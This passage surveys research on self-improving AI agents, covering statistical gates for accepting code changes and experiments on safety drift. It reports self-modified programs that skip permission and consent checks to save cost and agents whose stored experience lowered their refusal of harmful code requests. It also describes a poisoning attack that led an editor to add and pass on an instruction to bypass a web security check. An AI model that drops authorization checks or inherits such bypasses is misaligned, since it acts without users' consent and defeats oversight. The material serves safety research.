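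The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference that could easily be chance. The saving in processor time is much larger, although part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

In a longer run with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on unseen tasks from another version of the benchmark. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading scaffold written by people. They describe the result as "human-level", but they compared the agent with scaffolds that people designed, not with human programmers.

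Wang and colleagues also prove a link to the original Gödel machine. If a system knew the expected score of the best agent each clade would eventually produce, it could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every edit uses the same amount of the budget and that searching for proofs uses none of it. The last assumption removes one of the original machine's main difficulties. The real system can only estimate a clade's expected best score from past tests, so the theorem supports using that score as a target but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit will be an improvement.

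### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at editing its own code because that editing is a programming task. This advantage disappears in other fields. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't become better at changing its own code as a result. The step that proposes improvements is also fixed, and its instructions are specific to programming.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang is the first author of both this paper and *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and an editor that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The editor starts with only one instruction, to modify any part of the code. The language model, tasks, scoring and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the way parents are chosen in the main experiments.

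The hyperagents worked on programming, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. In programming they did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On new test papers, the median accuracy of the best agents rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The median stayed at 0 when the editor could not change. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also stayed at 0, but a version that people had adapted to the task reached 59 percent, and the hyperagents' lead over that version was not statistically significant.

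Without being asked, some editors built a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions about what had worked. According to one memory entry, an earlier version had been too harsh on papers and a later correction had gone too far, accepting 94 percent of them. In another case, an editor found that its agent was accepting 99 percent of papers and changed the agent, raising its accuracy from 49 to 63 percent.

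These tools could be useful for almost any task, so the researchers tested whether better editing carries over to a new task. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and assigned them to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the editor from changing, so that the result would reflect what it could already do, and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds.

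| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Editor only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editor. This is better evidence of improved self-modification than a rising task score, which a better task agent alone could produce. Editors from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same task.

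This experiment also has a low starting point, because the first agents again failed by giving answers in the wrong format. A new hyperagent that could improve its own editor reached 61 percent after 200 rounds, while hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience clearly helped the system early on, but there is little evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

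The number of rounds also measures effort imperfectly, since an evolved agent may call its language model more often in each round. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes giving old and new editors the same starting information, then comparing their gains against the number of tests, the amount of text processed and the computing time.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, the agents reinvented several standard methods for balancing promising candidates against untried ones. Their average test score across paper review and robot training was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

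### AI models that help build their successors

AI companies use a looser form of self-improvement, in which their models write code and carry out research tasks for the next generation of models, and people review the work. Many copies of a model work with people on a separate successor with newly trained weights, rather than one program editing itself. People decide what to train and whether to release it. The coding agents described above leave their weights unchanged and edit the surrounding code, and automatic test results determine which versions are kept.

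## Accepting a change on statistical evidence

The coding agents' scores may have risen partly by luck, because each system tried many changes on a limited number of tasks. This problem grows with every extra test. Suppose a developer tests twenty useless changes, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one change passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

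In a self-modifying system, that change then becomes part of the program, and later changes build on it.

The usual solution is to cap the total chance of error and divide it among the tests. With a total of 5 percent, each of the twenty tests gets 0.25 percent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The developer therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting one or more useless changes, even if the tests are not independent.

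Stricter tests also miss more real improvements. If a change has a 55 percent chance of winning each comparison with the current version, the best possible test with a 5 percent error rate accepts it about 73 percent of the time after 512 comparisons. With a 0.25 percent error rate, the best possible test accepts it less than 30 percent of the time. Raising that acceptance rate without loosening the test requires more comparisons.

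### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues built an error budget into a gate they call the Statistical Gödel Machine, which they first described in October 2025 and have since revised heavily. The gate requires statistical evidence, rather than a proof, that a change raises a chosen score.

The design separates proposing a change from confirming it. The proposer can use any method and can test candidates on development data any number of times. Once it has picked one, the system freezes the candidate, the current version, the test and the permitted error rate before collecting fresh evidence. If the system reused the development data, a candidate that had scored well on those data by chance would keep that advantage in the confirmation test.

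Let $\mu_k$ be the true average gain of the $k$th candidate to reach confirmation, compared with the version it would replace. Let $\alpha_k$ be the error rate permitted for that test and $\delta$ the total budget. The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

$$P(\text{accept } k \mid \text{history}) \le \alpha_k \ \text{ whenever } \mu_k \le 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

It follows that

$$P(\text{the system ever accepts a change with } \mu_k \le 0) \le \delta.$$

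The first assumption has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the proposer can learn from past results. One schedule that meets the second assumption is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, whose total never exceeds $\delta$ however many tests are run. If $\delta$ is 5 percent, the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent. Each test uses up its share even if the candidate is rejected.

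If the score keeps the same definition and the system installs exactly what it tested, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ no update ever lowers the true score. This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's because the gate compares a candidate only with the current version, not with what a longer search might find. A change that raises the average score can also cause a rare disaster.

### What the budget costs

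One of the tests works like a bet. The system starts with $1 and compares the candidate with the current version on randomly drawn tasks. Each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. A test at the 5 percent level therefore requires $20, while the tenth test in the schedule above requires $2,200. To have that much after 512 comparisons, the candidate needs 290 wins in the first case and 301 in the second. A change that wins 55 percent of the time would average about 282 wins, fewer than either test requires.

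Wu and colleagues calculated how often such a change would pass if the gate checked the money after 32, 128 and 512 comparisons. They also calculated the best that any test could do with the same error rate and at most 512 comparisons.

| Test | Permitted error rate | Betting test accepts | Best possible test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st in the schedule | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
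| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the tenth attempt even the best one misses this improvement about 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test in this model uses at most a fixed number of comparisons, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and improvements remain. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the last acceptance will come. Resetting the budget would let the system continue but would void the original lifetime guarantee.

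Two experiments tested this trade-off. In the first, the system chose how many intervals to use in Simpson's rule, a standard way to approximate the area under a curve. The score was the share of 36 areas it calculated to within 0.001. When the system kept every change that looked good in a short screening test, it made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs, and its final score averaged 75.8 percent. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances and reached 77.7 percent, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Confirming each candidate separately, with no shared budget, did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons. When the required accuracy was 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the full method.

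The second experiment used invented changes with known effects over 40 rounds. Separate tests at 5 percent accepted a useless or harmful change in 3 to 4 percent of runs, and the shared budget cut this to 0.2 percent or less. However, nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect. The separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. Where the largest available gain was small, the shared budget accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the separate tests, and produced roughly a quarter of the improvement. That loss isn't worth accepting unless useless changes do harm that the score doesn't measure, such as making code harder to check.

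A designer could instead accept any change unless it lowers the score by more than a small tolerance. This test is easier to pass, but the losses can add up. With a tolerance of one point, twenty accepted changes could lower the score by twenty points.

### One change accepted and one rejected

Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a neural network that sorts photographs into the 100 categories of ImageNet-100. They trained the network from scratch, then trained three copies of it for another 20 passes through the data. The copies differed only in their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. One copy kept the old rate, to show what extra training alone would achieve. The copy that did best on the development images went on to confirmation, where the gate compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.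 The researchers repeated the process once.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on development images | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Permitted error rate | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Only the candidate was right | 3,941 draws | 401 draws |
| Only the current network was right | 954 draws | 405 draws |
| Gain in confirmation | 11.95 points | −0.02 points |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |

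On 12,804 further images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The copy that kept its old learning rate reached 68.8 percent, so extra training accounts for 3.4 of the 12 points. The rejected candidate scored 0.04 points higher than the network it would have replaced. It was therefore rejected for lack of evidence of a gain, which doesn't show that the change was harmful.

The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs. A separate 5 percent test would also have rejected the second candidate. The certificates apply only to the pool of confirmation images. The system can reuse this pool because it draws new random samples from it after freezing each candidate, but repeated feedback could still produce a network that performs better on those images than on others.

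Careless record-keeping can also undermine a certificate. The first version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark. According to the revised version, that figure came from a different baseline comparison, and the matched runs show a gain of 1.5 points.

### Changes that outgrow the data

Even a real improvement can make later learning less reliable. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the utility-learning tension (*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, 2025). (This is not the Wang of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) A change may raise performance now by letting the system represent more complicated rules, but each such change also gives it more rules to choose from. Eventually, a finite amount of data is no longer enough to determine which rule to learn.

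They measure the size of this set by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a family of yes-or-no rules, it is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is at least $k$" can label any single temperature either way, but none can label one temperature yes and a higher one no, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is between $a$ and $b$" have VC dimension 2. If a family can label a set of 150 examples in every possible way, a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the rule is right, because the family could have fitted random labels just as well.

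Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every rule that the system could come to use through any sequence of changes its gate allows. The boundary theorem states that

$$\text{learning keeps its general guarantee} \iff \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) < \infty.$$

The guarantee is that, for any margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some number of examples is enough to learn a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best available one with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever distribution the data come from. If $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) = K$, the number needed is roughly proportional to $(K + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, so a system with ten times the capacity needs up to about ten times the data.

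An earlier form of the theorem limited the capacity of each version of the system separately, which is not enough. A version that can represent only one rule has VC dimension 0, but a system that can switch among infinitely many such versions after seeing the data can fit anything.

The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A system without that guarantee may still learn successfully from the data it actually meets. Large neural networks often have far more capacity than this theory would allow for their data, and many still do well on new examples. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may generalize well, but the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. That is plausible, though they offer little evidence for it.

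### A cap on capacity

Their proposed remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes two checks. The new version may use only rules from a fixed set with VC dimension at most $K$, and its error on a separate validation set must fall by enough:

$$\hat{R}(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau), \qquad \varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}.$$

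Here $\hat{R}$ is the measured error, $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. With probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the measured error of every rule in the set is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error. The old version's true error may be as much as $\varepsilon_V$ below its measured error, and the new version's as much as $\varepsilon_V$ above, so a measured drop of $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$ leaves a true drop of at least $\tau$.

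Unlike an error budget, the bound covers every rule in the fixed set at once, so the system can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes. However, it requires a wide margin. With $K = 10$, $\delta_V = 0.05$ and 10,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.036, even if we ignore a constant factor, so a change must cut the measured error by more than seven percentage points. Each accepted change also lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 40 percent, cannot fall below 35 percent and $\tau$ is one point, the gate can accept at most five changes.

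An early version of the paper reports a test of the Two-Gate rule on a synthetic classification task with 150 training examples. The system could keep adding higher powers of its inputs to a simple statistical model. Its final error on new examples was 35.0 percent under the rule, and 40.9 percent when it accepted every increase in capacity that did not worsen its training error. Because 35 percent of the labels were randomly flipped, the result under the Two-Gate rule is close to the best that any rule could achieve.

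The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap, because the Two-Gate system also had a validation check that the other system lacked. That check was weaker than the theory requires, because the experiment multiplied the formula for $\varepsilon_V$ by 0.1. Without that factor, a cap of 31 and only 60 validation examples would make $\varepsilon_V$ about 0.75, and no change could ever pass.

To keep the cap in force, Wang and colleagues also require that the system either cannot edit the gate or can edit it only in ways that preserve the cap.

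### Wrong scores and changing conditions

Both methods can show that a measured quantity has improved, but not that it was the right quantity to measure. In the earlier example, five updates halve a program's true score while each raises its measured score, so a statistical gate with enough data would accept all five. Collecting more data would not correct this, because it only reduces uncertainty about the measured score.

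Both methods also assume that the test data resemble what the system will meet later. A fraud detector's certificate may be accurate when issued but become worthless once criminals change their methods. The system can also cause such a shift itself, for example if people send it harder tasks because it has improved. Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods, each with its own budget, does not solve this. Each period still needs evidence that matches its conditions.

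People may need to correct a system when conditions change, and a high score today does not show that corrections will still work. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose testing this by giving each new version a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how far the effect extends to examples outside the batch. They tried it on two copies of a small classifier, one that stopped training at a set limit and one that trained well past it. The copies had almost the same accuracy, 91.7 and 91.5 percent. After identical corrections, the first improved by 0.50 points on new examples and the second by 0.44. The reported spread around each figure was more than 0.3 points, so the experiment illustrates how to run such a test but is weak evidence that longer training made the classifier harder to correct.

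## An experiment on whether safety lasts across generations

Test results can also go out of date when the rules of a task change. Suppose an agent asks a service for permission before each protected action. A later version stores the answer and asks again only when the version number on its permission token changes. It passes every test and runs faster. Then the service introduces delegated permission, in which one user's right to act depends on a grant held by another. If someone withdraws that grant, the permission ends but the token's version number stays the same, so the agent keeps acting on its stored answer, whereas the original version would have asked again and stopped.

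*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a faulty version keeps running once tests can reveal such a fault, and how the system gets back to a correct one. The Zhang cited here is Yunbei Zhang, not the Jenny Zhang of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### How the experiment works

A language model, the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that performs protected actions. The editor itself never changes. There are four kinds of task:

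- **Session authorization:** return a record only while the session has permission.
- **Filesystem containment:** write only inside an authorized folder, even if a link redirects the path.
- **Tool approval:** run a tool only within limits on amount, number of uses and time.
- **User consent:** act for a simulated user only while the user's agreement covers the action.

Each lineage starts from a correct program, the founder. In every generation, the editor receives one version and proposes two changed versions. The gate tests both proposals and the current program, and the system usually runs the passing version that uses the fewest resources. In the approval and consent tasks, asking for permission uses 12 units and acting uses one, so skipping checks is the obvious way to use less. The editor's instructions require it to preserve every authorization rule.

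Each test is a sequence of events. In one recorded case, a user allows two publishing requests and then withdraws consent before two more. A faulty program checked the consent's scope, remaining uses and expiry, but not whether anything had changed since the user gave it, so it carried out all four requests. A repaired program also compared the saved version number with the current one, and it refused the last two. The repair raised the program's cost from 16 units to 50.

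The simulated environment records each action itself, so a program cannot hide an action by returning nothing. Versions pass or fail on the public tests alone, and hidden tests only measure the results. A program is unsafe if it takes any unauthorized action. To be fully correct, it must also complete all permitted work, so a program that refuses everything is safe but not fully correct.

### A new rule breaks old shortcuts

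In one study, three editors each produced 24 lineages, with the full set of tests in use from the start. After four generations, permission began to depend on either a grant further up a chain or a security classification. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by then, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the founders remained correct.

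GPT's shortcuts were valid until the rules changed, so this result doesn't show that it edits carelessly. In a separate study with unchanged rules, all 792 program selections in its lineages were fully correct.

The gate received new tests along with the new rules. When the system kept editing and retesting its current program, it ran no unsafe programs from the next generation on. When it chose programs from an archive by their recorded results, all 22 unsafe programs were still running six generations later. It made 132 unsafe selections over those generations, and in 123 of them a new proposal that passed the current tests was available.

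An archive supplies both the program to run and the program to edit next. Zhang and colleagues varied which of these had to pass the current tests. They also wrote independent tests, which combine events in ways the original tests do not.

| What must pass the current tests | Unsafe at the end, original tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
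| Only the program to edit | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the program to edit gave the editor a safe starting point but left the unsafe programs running.

### Old scores that outrank a repair

A longer study used parts of existing search systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. GPT and Sonnet produced 48 histories, and the new rule took effect after eight edits. When the search used old scores, 22 histories were still running unsafe programs after 100 edits, even though each of their archives contained a correct program. GPT produced all 22.

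In one history, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the current tests. The system kept choosing it even though correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor wrote any new code.

The table compares the two methods after 60 edits, with the first 20 edits in common.

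| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old decision for request B look current. The original tests never mixed requests this way, so refreshing the scores could not reveal the fault.

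The problem seen with GPT also occurred with Sonnet, in a task built on Casbin, a real access-control library. Relying on old scores left unsafe programs running in 12 of 24 histories. Choosing by current results removed all 12 failures.

### What runs when every proposal fails

A gate can reject a program without stopping it. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the program now running and $A_g$ the set of versions that pass in generation $g$, chosen from that program and the two proposals. The "keep" rule is

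$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best version in } A_g & \text{if any version passes,} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none does.} \end{cases}$$

The current program is one of the three candidates, so if none passes, it has failed too. The second line would make sense if the current program worked and the proposals didn't.

To isolate this rule, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. All three candidates failed in six cases with GPT and eight with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the founder restored safety. Returning to the founder was certain to work because the founder was known to be correct. The more useful finding is that even strong editors sometimes fail to produce a working repair at the first attempt.

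Weak editors can stay stuck on an unsafe program for much longer. Another study followed 198 lineages from correct starting programs. After full testing began, the system selected an unsafe program 346 times, each time by rejecting every proposed change and keeping the existing code. Qwen accounted for 345 of these selections.

Designers have several alternatives.

| Rule when nothing passes | What runs next | Main drawback |
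|---|---|---|
| Keep | The failed program | Unauthorized actions can continue |
| Return to the founder | The first program | It loses later savings, and new rules may make the founder wrong |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | There may be no such version |
| Pause | Nothing | Permitted work stops too |

Before rolling back to an earlier version, developers need to test it again under the current rules. In each of 72 lineages, the researchers took the latest version that had passed all the old tests and ran it under the new rules. Only 37 of these versions were fully correct, while 20 were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways.

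In one study, a new requirement for a receipt invalidated every earlier version, including the founder, in 24 histories. The editors produced a passing version in the first generation in 23 of these histories and in the second generation in the other one. In that history, the keep rule let an unsafe program run until the repair arrived, while pausing prevented this. A sensible policy is therefore to roll back if an earlier version passes the current tests and to pause otherwise.

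Restoring old code also doesn't undo a payment or an email that has already been sent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to reverse, and recommends separate authorization and physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

### Which version to edit next

The system can edit one version while running another. To test whether it matters which version is edited, Zhang and colleagues had three editors, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, repair 42 failed programs from their own earlier runs, working from either the current code or the founder. The gate, the feedback and the keep rule were the same in both conditions. After six generations, 14 of the programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the current code, compared with one when they worked from the founder.

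A likely explanation is that the founder already contains the check that the failed program lacks, so an editor working from the founder only has to leave the check in place rather than notice that it is missing. Most of the difference came from Qwen, since GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all 42 programs from either starting point.

A lineage can end with a good result despite earlier failures. In the study of 198 lineages, all 66 of Sonnet's lineages ended with a correct program, but 39 of them had run an unsafe one earlier.

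### The savings that remain

The largest study followed 288 lineages under each of several conditions for 12 generations. The table gives the average reduction in the cost of checks and actions relative to the founder.

| Condition | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions as they happen | 253 | 47.9% |
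| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

In the first two conditions, the gate used only half of the test categories for the first three generations. The 60.9 percent saving is overstated because some programs saved money by skipping checks they needed. By the third generation of the consent task, editing the current program had cut costs by 70.6 percent, but only 15.3 percent of the programs were safe. Blocking unauthorized actions made every program safe, but 35 still failed to do all their permitted work.

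These savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the edits save. If each version handles 100 batches, the total cost is about 35 percent below the founder's with validated rollback and 37 percent below with full tests from the start. Neither figure includes the cost of running the editor.

### Other measurements of safety drift

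Authorization rules have exact answers, but other experiments measure broader behaviour, such as whether an agent refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended, undesirable results "misevolution". They had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model summarize lessons from three rounds of programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before it had these lessons and 54.4 percent with them, although its weights had not changed. Telling it to treat the lessons as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 percent.

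The timing of the decline varied with the kind of update. Models that trained themselves became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was one simulated run with ten test questions, so the exact round means little, but it shows how a sudden failure could go unnoticed between tests.

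Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause. They let agents store experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven models then carried out more harmful requests. In one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 51 percent. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with equally long system instructions, the share was 38 percent, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. The stored experience describes how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

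Comparing a self-updating agent with one that doesn't update helps separate drift from ordinary mistakes, but the result depends on the choice of test cases. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, report that self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matched agents without updates failed none. The researchers had searched for cases where only the updating agent failed, so the zero is not an estimate of how often the other agents fail. Across all the candidate tests the search produced, the updating agents failed 32 percent and the others 24 percent, a much smaller but still clear gap. Updating also raised the share of tasks completed in the 720 tests from 35.7 to 47.2 percent.

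Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to control drift over up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in an answer's meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution, and the process stops if the index passes 0.44. Across 189 tasks, the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for each kind of task. The model broke no explicit constraints in programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on questions about truthfulness.

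This experiment is weak evidence about self-modification. The cycles prompt a model to revise its answers, and the paper describes no change to the model's weights or code. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't run a version without the safeguards, so the results cannot show that the safeguards kept drift low. The index measures distance from the original answer, so correcting a mistake can raise it. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

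*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an isolated failure from one that persists and affects later versions. By that standard, a lower refusal rate after an update shows a loss of safety, but finding out whether the loss built up gradually requires testing the versions in between. The theoretical series of five updates that halves a program's true score is drift in this stricter sense. Most of the authorization failures are not, because they involve one faulty program that stays in use.

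### What small test tasks leave open

The authorization programs are short, their rules are explicit, and the environment has the right answer to every request. The main comparisons also assume a correct founder and accurate tests. A developer who wants an agent to refuse harmful requests has no equally exact test, so a gate would sometimes accept an unsafe version or reject a safe one.

The counts do not estimate how often deployed agents fail, because several studies deliberately started from failed programs and many of the unsafe selections came from a few lineages. Zhang and colleagues also tried more realistic airline and retail conversations, in which a customer withdraws permission. When four further exchanges followed the withdrawal, the agents proposed unauthorized changes in 42 of 224 cases before any self-improvement and in 40 after six generations. These were serious errors, but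 there was no sign that self-improvement had made them more common.

The editor stayed fixed in all these studies, but a hyperagent can rewrite its own editor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on such a system. Poisoned test tasks led the editor to add an instruction to bypass a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.
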